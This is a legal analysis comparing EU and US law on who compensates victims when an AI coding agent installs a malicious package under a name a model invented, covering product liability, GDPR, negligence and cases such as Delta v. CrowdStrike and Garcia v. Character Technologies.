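Putting the duty on the photo firm makes sense because only the firm knows what the new package will be able to reach, and it could have kept the storage keys where no package could read them. The duty also works when nobody can tell whether a person or a model chose the package, because it is always clear whose name is on the app.

The case against relying on the firm alone is that the same mistake can reach thousands of firms at once. If the photo firm adds four new packages a week and spends ten minutes checking each one, the checks take about 35 hours a year, which is manageable. Ten thousand similar firms would spend about 350,000 hours, much of it on checks that a few vendors could build into their tools. Some firms will skip the checks anyway, and the developer whose model keeps generating nonexistent package names may face no penalty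 under either Act.

Defenders of the Act can reply that model developers will face indirect pressure, because vendors will avoid models that make their products hard to defend. This is plausible for vendors that can switch between models. The Act also already applies to developers that sell the agent themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, because they are manufacturers. The complaint that model developers have no duty therefore holds only for those that just sell access to a model or release weights.

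The duty to check components should stay with the manufacturer, because nobody else sees the whole finished product. But a firm that discovers an invented package should have to tell the company whose tool installed it, and that company should have to tell the model developer. A report would take a few minutes and could protect every other customer of the same tool. Without it, the developer can truthfully say it didn't know its model was still recommending a package that had already caused a breach.

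## When does EU law make someone compensate the victim?

EU product liability law covers only one of the four losses in the photo-app case, the erased photos, and the photo firm is most clearly liable for them. The 2,000 consumers could also sue the tool vendor and the model developer, but that is much harder because they would have to show that the coding agent itself was defective. The hobbyist has a better claim against the vendor, because the agent installed the package on the hobbyist's own computer. People whose email addresses leaked must rely on data protection law, and the two businesses mainly on their contracts.

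The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, contains the rules on erased photos. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm.

### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

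Older apps stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention erased data, and lawyers disagreed about whether it treated software as a product. An update can bring an older app under the new rules if it is a substantial modification, such as an unforeseen new function that makes the app riskier. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) refers to "any substantial modification or update", which could include routine updates, but the directive itself mentions only substantial ones. For simplicity, suppose the photo firm first releases its app in January 2027.

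Each country must write the rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

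Victims could lose their claims because of the delays. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can't enforce a directive against a private company if the country hasn't transposed it into national law. If Spain still hasn't done so when the photos disappear, a Spanish consumer would have to persuade a judge to interpret existing law broadly enough to cover the loss, or sue the Spanish state for the delay.

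### The consumers' claim against the photo firm

The firm's app is a product because the directive covers software regardless of how customers use it. The directive is broader in this respect than the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes most services used only through a browser. The storage on the firm's servers is also covered as a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions.

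The firm is the manufacturer because it develops the app and sells it under its own name. Under Article 8, it is also liable for harm from any defective component it built into the app or let someone else build in. Recital 15 applies this rule to free packages. A volunteer who gives a package away outside any business hasn't placed it on the market, so victims can't use the directive against the volunteer, but they can use it against the firm that put the package into a commercial product. It makes no difference that an AI chose the package or that the firm has only ten employees.

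Recital 13 excludes information, including "the mere source code of software", and Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) reads this as excluding source code in general. That would be a large exception, because most packages on npm and PyPI contain source code that a computer can run directly. Raphael Brenner reads the exclusion more narrowly in the German journal *Recht Digital*, according to the website KI-Codex. He agrees that source code is information, but thinks a developer who gives it to a manufacturer for use in a product can still be liable as the maker of a defective component. Neither reading helps the photo firm, because its finished app is software that runs.

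#### What makes the app defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Consumers who store photos with a company can reasonably expect that a stranger with one stolen key can't erase them all. A warning in the app that data may disappear wouldn't help the company much, because under recital 31 warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

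This argument works even if the package never reaches the customers. If it stole the keys from a programmer's computer and the firm deleted it before the next release, the app never contained a malicious component, but the storage service was still unsafe.

#### Which losses count

Article 6 covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. The table shows what this means for the four losses.

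| Loss | Product Liability Directive | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 2,000 consumers' photos | Covered, except photos that someone also uses for work | Data protection law, especially for distress |
| (b) 50,000 leaked email addresses | Not covered, because a leak doesn't destroy data | Data protection law |
| (c) The firm's own €300,000 | Not covered, because only individuals can claim | Contract with the tool vendor, up to the cap |
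| (d) The business customer's €100,000 | Not covered, because it is a company's pure economic loss | Contract with the photo firm |

The directive doesn't cover an individual's financial losses either, unless they result from one of the listed kinds of harm. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's decision to make customers bear losses from its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money.

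The directive limits compensation for data more than for property. If a wedding photographer uses one laptop for work and family, the directive covers damage to the laptop but not to the client photos on it. Recital 22 excludes data used even partly for work, to avoid too many lawsuits.

The firm might argue that it uses all the photos professionally, since storing them is its business. A court would probably reject this and look at how the consumers use the photos. Otherwise, the directive would cover online storage services but almost none of the data people keep there.

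Victims may receive little compensation. Under recital 20, they have no material loss if they can get the data back for free, for instance from a backup. If they can't, they can claim the cost of recovery, but national law decides whether they also get anything for sentimental value. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), applies the ordinary German rule on the cost of restoring damaged property. Under German law, victims normally get nothing for sentimental value, so they may get very little for photos that nobody can restore.

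If each consumer spends €50 on recovering photos from old phones and relatives' computers, the total is €100,000. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new one has no minimum, so these small claims are possible. A consumer organisation can combine them in one case.

#### How the consumers can prove their case

The consumers have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But Article 10 requires a court to presume part of this in several situations:

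- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect.
- If an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
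- If proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The second should become important in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements begin to apply. In Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects that breaking a purely formal requirement usually won't be enough to trigger this presumption. If so, a missing list of components wouldn't help the consumers much, but a failure to protect stored photos would.

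The consumers may not need the last presumption against the photo firm, because the firm's own records should show what happened. Once their claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the firm to disclose those records in an understandable form. The article applies only to parties in the case, so consumers who sue only the firm can't use it to obtain the tool vendor's records, though national law may offer another way.

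Businesses and claimants are likely to disagree about what "excessively difficult" means. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that seems easier for claimants to satisfy. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this, because the directive is meant to set the same level of protection in every member state.

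#### The firm's defences

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on the market. If the firm added the malicious package in a March update, it could argue that the app was safe in January. But Article 11 removes this defence for software, updates and related services under the manufacturer's control, and for missing security updates. The firm controlled its update and storage service, so it would lose this argument. It would also lose if a hijacked version of a trusted package arrived automatically, because the firm had set up its system to accept new versions.

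The firm also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what a ten-person firm knew. Researchers have been warning about invented package names since 2023, and somebody could have found the malicious code by inspecting the package. Finnish law doesn't allow this defence.

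Under Article 13, the firm can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker if its product was also defective. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a security flaw. The victims still have to show a defect, because even a reasonably secure product can be hacked. The firm can ask to pay less if the victims were careless, for example by keeping no other copy of their photos. German courts have reduced businesses' compensation for this reason, but consumers could reply that they paid the firm to keep their photos safe.

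Finally, the firm can't use its terms of service to avoid paying. Article 15 prohibits any limit on this liability towards victims, whether in a contract or in national law, so a €100 cap would have no effect. The victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but they must normally sue within ten years of the product's release.

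### Can the consumers sue the tool vendor?

The consumers might prefer to sue the vendor, which probably has far more money. They couldn't hold the vendor liable as the maker of a component, because the agent isn't part of the app. The agent wrote code and ran commands, but the finished app works without it, much as a car works without the machine that welded it.

The code that the agent wrote *is* part of the app. On Brenner's reading, a freelance programmer who supplied such code could be liable as a component maker. The consumers might compare the vendor to that programmer, and the vendor would reply that the firm wrote the code with the vendor's tool. The comparison wouldn't help the consumers here anyway, because the attacker wrote the malicious package.

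The consumers' other option is to treat the agent as a defective product in its own right. Their argument would be:

1. The agent is a product and the vendor is its manufacturer.
2. People can claim for harm from a defective product even if they never bought or used it.
3. The agent was defective.
4. The defect caused the loss of the photos.

The first premise is fairly well supported. Recital 13 treats software developers, including AI system providers, as manufacturers, and Freshfields expects that the provider of an AI system will typically count as one.

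The second also has good support in the text. Article 5 gives a claim to "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product, so a pedestrian can sue the maker of a car with faulty brakes. The vendor could object that the directive has a special rule for component makers but none for companies whose tools help make other products, which suggests that lawmakers didn't have those companies in mind. But Article 8 makes the manufacturer of *any* defective product liable, without an exception for tools.

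#### Did the agent do more than give information?

The vendor would next object that a package name is information, not a product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a newspaper column recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the incorrect advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The ruling concerned the 1985 directive, but recital 13 of the 2024 directive takes the same approach.

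A chat assistant that prints an invented package name somewhat resembles that newspaper, but the newspaper only carried the advice, while the assistant's software produced it. KI-Codex treats an AI's output as a possible symptom of defective software, although the output isn't itself a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* also examines whether the new rules cover chatbots. Courts will have to choose between these approaches, and for now a claim based only on a bad suggestion looks risky.

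The objection is much weaker in the photo-app case because the agent installed the package itself. The consumers would be complaining about what the software did, as they would if a robot lawnmower had damaged their garden.

Recital 18 offers the vendor a similar defence. A manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of someone else's component merely by making this technically possible or "recommending certain brands". So if the assistant only names a package, the vendor hasn't taken on responsibility for it as part of its own product. But the recital concerns other companies' components, so it doesn't excuse a defect in the assistant itself. Installing a package also goes well beyond recommending it.

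#### Was the agent defective?

The third premise is the hardest to establish. The vendor can argue that the public can't expect an agent that never invents package names, because every major model tested so far invents some. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so if a rival's agent refuses packages less than a week old, that alone doesn't prove this one is unsafe.

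The consumers would focus on the installation instead. The risk was well known, and checking the package's age is easy. Under recital 32, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The vendor also has to allow for foreseeable human weakness, and recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A programmer who approves the hundredth install command of the day without reading it is closely comparable. Anthropic's finding that paid testers let most dangerous commands through would help the consumers show that such behaviour is foreseeable.

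A court could reasonably find an agent defective if it installs a three-day-old package from an unnamed author without any check or warning. A court would be less likely to find a defect if the agent stopped, gave the package's age and asked whether to install it. No court has ruled under the new rules yet, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out when software errors lead to compensation.

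#### Did the defect cause the loss?

The agent installed the package, which stole the keys. The attacker then used them to erase the photos, because the firm's storage let one key erase everything. National law decides how remote a cause can be and still create liability. But if the agent's defect was a real cause, Article 13 prevents the vendor from reducing its liability by blaming the attacker or the firm, since both are third parties from the consumers' point of view.

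The consumers would also have to prove that the agent, rather than a programmer, chose the package. If they sued the vendor, they could ask the court to make it disclose its logs. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record security-relevant activity from December 2027, so an agent that keeps no record of what it installs may then be presumed defective. Freshfields sees AI systems as prime candidates for the presumption based on technical complexity, but the vendor could argue that ordinary logs make this case simple enough to prove.

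If the consumers win against both companies, they can collect the full €100,000 from either one.

### The model developer's position

The model developer could be liable as the maker of a component. If the agent calls the model over the internet and can't work without it, the model is probably a related service and so a component of the agent. Under Article 8, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The consumers would therefore have to show that both the model and the agent were defective.

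A general-purpose model probably isn't defective just because it invents 4% of package names. Its developer may sell it for translation and tax questions as well as code, and it can't install anything until a tool vendor gives it access to a computer. Article 11 also exempts a component maker if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, so the developer would argue that the vendor should have added a check before installation.

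The vendor would respond with evidence like that of Spira and colleagues, who found that the same Cursor tool was far more accurate with one Claude model than with another. This difference suggests that some of the fault lies with the model. But it may also suggest that the vendor chose the wrong model, in which case both the vendor and the model's developer could be liable.

Developers may avoid the directive if they release a model as free, open-source software outside a commercial activity. A university that gives away a model is probably exempt, and a tool vendor that builds the model into a paid agent then takes on the liability alone. It is less clear whether a company that gives away a model to attract customers is exempt. Januschewsky isn't sure but thinks the business context matters more than the fact that the model is free.

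This matters only if the vendor and the developer are separate companies. When Anthropic or OpenAI sells an agent that runs on its own model, the consumers only have to show that the agent as a whole was defective.

### Why the hobbyist has a better claim

In the hobbyist's case, the agent installed the malicious package on a private computer, and the package wiped it. Suppose the loss is again €1,500. The causal chain is much shorter because no photo firm is involved. The directive covers the private files and would also cover damage to the computer, which is separate property from the agent.

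The hobbyist doesn't have to show that the vendor was careless or that its terms were unfair. Under Article 15, the €120 cap in Anthropic's Irish-law consumer terms also doesn't apply to a product liability claim. If the vendor is outside the EU, the hobbyist can also sue any importer or authorised representative it has in the EU.

The vendor can still deny that the agent was defective and can argue that the hobbyist was partly at fault. The strength of the claim depends on how the installation happened.

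| What happened | Vendor's best argument | Hobbyist's chances |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant printed the command and the hobbyist ran it | The package name was only information | Doubtful |
| The agent asked and the hobbyist clicked "approve" | The hobbyist should have checked | Reasonable, but a court may reduce the award |
| The agent installed the package without asking | No agent can catch every malicious package | Best of the three |

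If a court put 20% of the blame on a hobbyist who clicked "approve", the award would fall to €1,200. A large reduction would be hard to justify if the prompt showed only a plausible package name.

Vendors would be more exposed to a hobbyist with one wiped computer than to the photo firm with its €300,000 loss, because the directive protects the hobbyist, while the firm can rely only on its contract. A vendor could respond by making the agent more cautious on personal plans than on business ones, even though business users hold far more of other people's data.

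### Compensation for leaked email addresses

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the 50,000 people whose addresses leaked. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because a company violated the GDPR can claim compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress. In *UI v. Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a violation without damage isn't enough, but that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

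Liability under the GDPR isn't fully strict. After hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court ruled in *VB v. Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the organisation holding the data has to prove that its security was appropriate. A photo firm that installed a days-old package without looking at it, close to the keys for its whole storage system, would struggle to prove this. The Court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

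The sums could be much larger than those for the photos. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 as compensation for people whose only harm was losing control of their data in a Facebook leak. At that rate, the photo firm would owe €5 million if all 50,000 people claimed, and €100,000 if one in 50 did. A court might award less for an email address alone, since the Facebook leak linked people's names to their phone numbers.

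People who lost their photos may also have a claim under the GDPR. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and the duty to keep data secure includes protecting it from destruction. Someone who lost the only pictures of a dead parent could therefore claim for distress, even where national product liability law covers only recovery costs.

People affected by the breach probably can't claim compensation from the tool vendor or the model developer under Article 82 of the GDPR, even if the tool contributed to the breach. Article 82 applies to companies that decide how to use personal data ("controllers") and those that handle it for them ("processors"). The photo firm is at least one of these. The vendor would usually be neither for the customer database, unless its agent was also processing the addresses for the firm.

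### Claims based on carelessness

The Product Liability Directive leaves national negligence law in place. A victim can use negligence law for losses that the directive doesn't cover, but has to prove that someone was at fault. The scope of negligence law differs greatly between countries, as the business customer's €100,000 loss shows.

German negligence law mainly protects health, property and similar rights, so a careless vendor normally owes nothing for pure economic loss to a company it has no contract with. The business customer would have to sue the photo firm under their contract. Even the consumers could have difficulty claiming in negligence, because their photos were on someone else's servers.

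French law is more generous because its general rule covers any damage that someone's fault causes, including pure economic loss. In the *Bois Rouge* case (2020), a sugar factory lost production after a fire at a power plant cut off its energy supply. France's highest court confirmed that an outsider to a contract can claim for loss caused by a breach of it. The business customer could make a similar argument if the vendor broke its contract with the photo firm. But the court held in 2024 that the contract's limits on liability can also apply to the outsider, so the customer might face the same €6,000 cap as the firm.

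In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Under the directive, courts would in some cases have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. For a coding agent, which isn't normally a high-risk system, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

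The AI Act doesn't give the victims of a breach a right to compensation. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, which is a weak answer for victims seeking compensation.

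Reviving the 2022 proposal might help a French business customer prove that a careless vendor caused its loss. A German customer would gain almost nothing, because the main obstacle there is that negligence law doesn't normally cover this kind of loss, however strong the proof.

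## How would US courts divide the loss?

US courts would probably leave the photo firm with most of its €300,000 loss. The consumers who lost their photos would have a claim against the firm, but a claim against the tool vendor or the model developer looks harder to win than in the EU. People whose email addresses leaked might not be able to sue at all. Section 230 shields the registry from most claims.

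There is no well-known US lawsuit over a package that an AI recommended, so any prediction has to draw on cases about flight charts, chatbots, faulty updates and stolen data. Most of the relevant law is state law, so on the same facts a plaintiff can recover the full loss in California and nothing in Virginia.

### The contract comes first

The photo firm and the hobbyist have both accepted the vendor's terms, so their first obstacle is the liability cap, which is €6,000 for the firm in the earlier example. Warranty law doesn't help much. In nearly every state, a seller of goods implicitly promises that they are fit for ordinary use, but a seller can avoid this by selling "as is", and it isn't clear that a subscription to online software counts as goods.

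The consumers' contract is with the photo firm. Many US consumer contracts require arbitration and forbid class actions, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules against class-action bans. If the photo firm's terms contain such a ban, 2,000 people who lost €50 each would have to bring separate cases, and few would do so.

The clause can backfire, though. Suppose the terms make the photo firm pay €500 in arbitration fees per case, and one law firm files all 2,000 cases. The photo firm would owe €1 million in fees for claims worth €100,000.

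### Financial losses and the economic loss rule

The economic loss rule stops most people from suing in negligence or product liability for a purely financial loss. It limits two companies with a contract to the remedies they agreed on. Where the parties have no contract, it prevents one accident from leading to claims from everyone who lost business because of it.

The business customer's €100,000 loss is of the second kind. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claim because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. California makes an exception for a "special relationship", for instance when a contractor's work is meant to benefit a particular tenant. A coding agent's vendor has probably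 never heard of the photo firm's customers, so the exception is unlikely to apply.

It is less clear whether erased photos are a financial loss or property damage. Courts disagreed on a similar question in two insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers had lost their programming had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that harm to data and software wasn't damage to tangible property if the hardware still worked. Under the second ruling, even the hobbyist with a wiped computer might have only a financial loss.

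Companies sued after a cyberattack routinely invoke the economic loss doctrine. *Negligence* (2026) describes a ransomware victim that sued the consultant it had hired to overhaul its data center and the company that sold it storage. Both defendants argued that the doctrine barred the negligence claims, but the court let part of the case go ahead.

### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike, a security company, is the closest test of what a business can recover from a software vendor. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta puts its loss at about $500 million.

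Delta's 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limits liability and excludes indirect losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss Delta's lawsuit, arguing that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a tort, NBC Philadelphia reported.

Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike in May 2025. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes Ellerbe's reasoning on the economic loss rule, which was that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have opted out of the rule in their contract. But Ellerbe let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim because Delta alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*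 notes that Ellerbe applied the "indulgent standards" of this early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A computer trespass claim and a narrower fraud claim also survived.

Transportation Today reported that the judge had thrown out most of the case, while AirlineGeeks reported that most of it had survived. The contract's liability cap matters more than how many claims survived. CrowdStrike's lawyer told reporters that Delta would recover "single-digit millions" at most, which is under 2% of its loss and about the same share as the photo firm could get from its vendor. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta could recover far more if it proves gross negligence.

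It hasn't yet had the chance. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence. It also recorded $18.1 million in costs from the outage and related matters that quarter, after insurance. So a large lawsuit can be expensive for the vendor even if a cap holds.

The photo firm would find it harder than Delta to show gross negligence. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers as soon as they loaded it, so almost any test would have caught the fault. A vendor can test its agent for invented package names, but the malicious package may not exist until weeks after the test. The firm could best compare its case to Delta's if the vendor had never checked what its agent does with a brand-new package from an unknown author.

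Passengers of Delta and other airlines also sued CrowdStrike. Like the photo firm's consumers, they had no contract with the vendor. A federal court in Texas dismissed the passengers' case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the Texas court dismissed the case because a federal law on airline deregulation blocks state-law claims related to airline services. That ruling wouldn't stop the photo firm's consumers, whose claims don't involve airline services.

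### Does anyone owe the victims care?

The photo firm probably owes a duty of care to the people whose data it stores. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had to take reasonable care of the data it collected from its staff, and that the staff could claim financial losses.

Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, but some are moving the same way. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Emerging Issues in Data Breach Litigation* reports on patients who sued a medical practice in Georgia after attackers took their Social Security numbers and insurance details. The practice argued that the patients had no direct evidence of poor security, only suspicion. The state's Court of Appeals accepted their allegations as long as they were specific. This helps victims a great deal, because an outsider rarely knows before a lawsuit begins how a company protected its data.

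It is harder to show that the vendor or the model developer owed a duty to its customer's customers. Both companies can foresee that a malicious package will expose other people's data, and foreseeability counts heavily in many states. But a court may hesitate to create a duty toward everyone whose data is handled by software that an AI helped write.

The vendor would probably also cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The court held that the book's publisher had no duty to check the text's accuracy. It also refused to require a warning that the book might be wrong, because the publisher would have had to check the text to know what to warn about.

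The comparison is imperfect because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom book, whereas the vendor's own product generates the package name. The court also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily, citing *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), in which *Good Housekeeping* magazine was liable for a defective product it had examined and given its seal. A vendor that advertises an agent that "verifies every package" would be in a similar position.

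### Mushroom guides, flight charts and package names

Strict liability applies only if the thing that harmed the victims was a product. The mushroom hunters argued that their book was a product. The court answered that the paper and ink might be, but the ideas weren't, and that strict liability for ideas could frighten people out of sharing them. The mushroom hunters offered to limit the rule to how-to books about dangerous activities, but the court thought nobody could separate those books from others.

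Several courts have nevertheless held that a flight chart is a product, although it too consists of information on paper. Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co* summarises a 1981 case about an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas while the crew was using Jeppesen's chart. The chart's figures were correct, but two of its drawings appeared to have the same scale when they did not. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), another appeals court also held that navigational charts are products because the company mass-produced and sold them, according to LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co*. The California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) concerned a jet that crashed in New York State and whose approach chart left out the highest ground near the airport.

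In the mushroom case, the court reconciled these rulings by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools that people follow directly. It said the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software might be treated like a compass if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

| | Mushroom guide | Flight chart | Suggested install command | Agent's installation |
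|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Descriptions to interpret | Technical data to follow | An exact command to run | A finished action |
| Who acts on it | The reader | The pilot | The programmer | The software |
| Is it a product? | No | Yes | Uncertain | Probably, if the complaint is about the agent's design |

An install command seems closer to the chart because it is exact and technical, and nobody reads it for its ideas. In one chart case, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was strictly liable even though it had accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure that the government had designed. A vendor whose agent copies an unclaimed package name from a company's website could face the same argument.

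But a model writes a new answer each time, often with paragraphs of explanation around the command, and a programmer who asks which of two packages is better wants an opinion. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) also favours the vendor. In that case, a federal appeals court held that a formula New Jersey judges used to assess defendants before trial wasn't a product, partly because information and recommendations generally aren't products.

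As in the EU, the vendor's position is much weaker if its agent installed the package, because software that downloads and runs an attacker's program is close to a malfunctioning compass.

### What the Character.AI case decided

The best-known ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes the company's argument that strict liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway rejected this argument in May 2025. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product where the mother's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions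 within the app".

Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* stresses the same limit, which would affect how the photo consumers word their claim. They would have a much better chance with a complaint about design, such as that the agent installs packages without checking who published them or when, than with a complaint that the model named the wrong package, which sounds like one about content.

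The case also involved Google, which supplied the app's language models. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses whether Google could be liable as a component maker. Conway let that claim proceed too, based on allegations that Google had been closely involved in integrating the models. A developer that only sells access to its model, and never sees the agent built on it, could argue that its role was much smaller.

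The judge decided only that the mother could try to prove that the app was defective and had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. The law professor Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes the ruling as part of a wider trend, because courts had already looked at the design of social media platforms in the same way.

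Even a clear ruling that a coding agent is a product would leave the economic loss rule in place. The ruling could help the consumers and the hobbyist if erased files count as property, but the photo firm would still have only a financial loss.

### The attacker's crime

The vendor will argue that a criminal caused the loss. US courts often accept this argument when the crime was unforeseeable. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many courts follow, a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that hands out room keys without checking names can't defend itself by arguing that a thief caused the guest's loss.

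This fits slopsquatting well, because the only serious reason to stop an agent from installing unknown packages is that an attacker may have published them. It fits the axios hijacking less well, because nobody had much reason to distrust axios the week before.

The vendor has a better argument about the firm's storage, which let an attacker erase everything with one stolen key. A jury would probably have to decide how much that mattered.

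States also differ on whether a jury can assign part of the blame to the attacker. In *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012), Georgia's Supreme Court held that it can, even if nobody has identified the attacker. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame for the consumers' €100,000 loss on the attacker, 25% on the firm and 15% on the vendor. In Georgia, where each defendant normally pays only its own share, the consumers would collect €40,000. In California, they could collect the full €100,000 in financial losses from either company.

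### The user's own fault

A plaintiff who was also careless may recover less, or nothing. The table assumes that a jury finds the vendor negligent but assigns 70% of the blame for the firm's €300,000 loss to the firm, and 20% of the blame for the hobbyist's €1,500 loss to the hobbyist. It leaves out the contractual caps.

| Rule | Example states | Photo firm recovers | Hobbyist recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
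| Award shrinks with the plaintiff's fault | California, New York | €90,000 | €1,200 |
| Same, but nothing if the plaintiff is mostly at fault | Texas | Nothing | €1,200 |
| Nothing if the plaintiff is at fault at all | Virginia, Maryland | Nothing | Nothing |

The vendor can't escape blame just by showing that every rival's agent behaves the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Hardly any tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still found their owner at fault, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Checking a package's age costs much less than a radio did. Published security guidance can also help show what reasonable care requires.

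### The four losses under US law

| Loss | Claim against the photo firm | Claim against the vendor or model developer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 2,000 consumers' photos | Good, but the firm's terms may require arbitration and cap the award | Possible if photos count as property and the agent as a defective product |
| (b) 50,000 leaked email addresses | Weak unless someone misuses them | Very weak |
| (c) The firm's own €300,000 | None | Contract, about €6,000, unless the firm proves gross negligence |
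| (d) The business customer's €100,000 | Contract, up to the firm's cap | The economic loss rule probably blocks it |

In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug* (1979), a shop lost many years of a family's home movies. The receipt limited the shop's liability to the price of blank film, but the Washington Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit. It upheld an award of $7,500, based on the films' value to the family, excluding unusual sentimental value. If courts followed this decision today, someone who lost twenty years of photos could recover much more than €50, and a term in the app limiting the firm's liability to a month's fee might be unenforceable.

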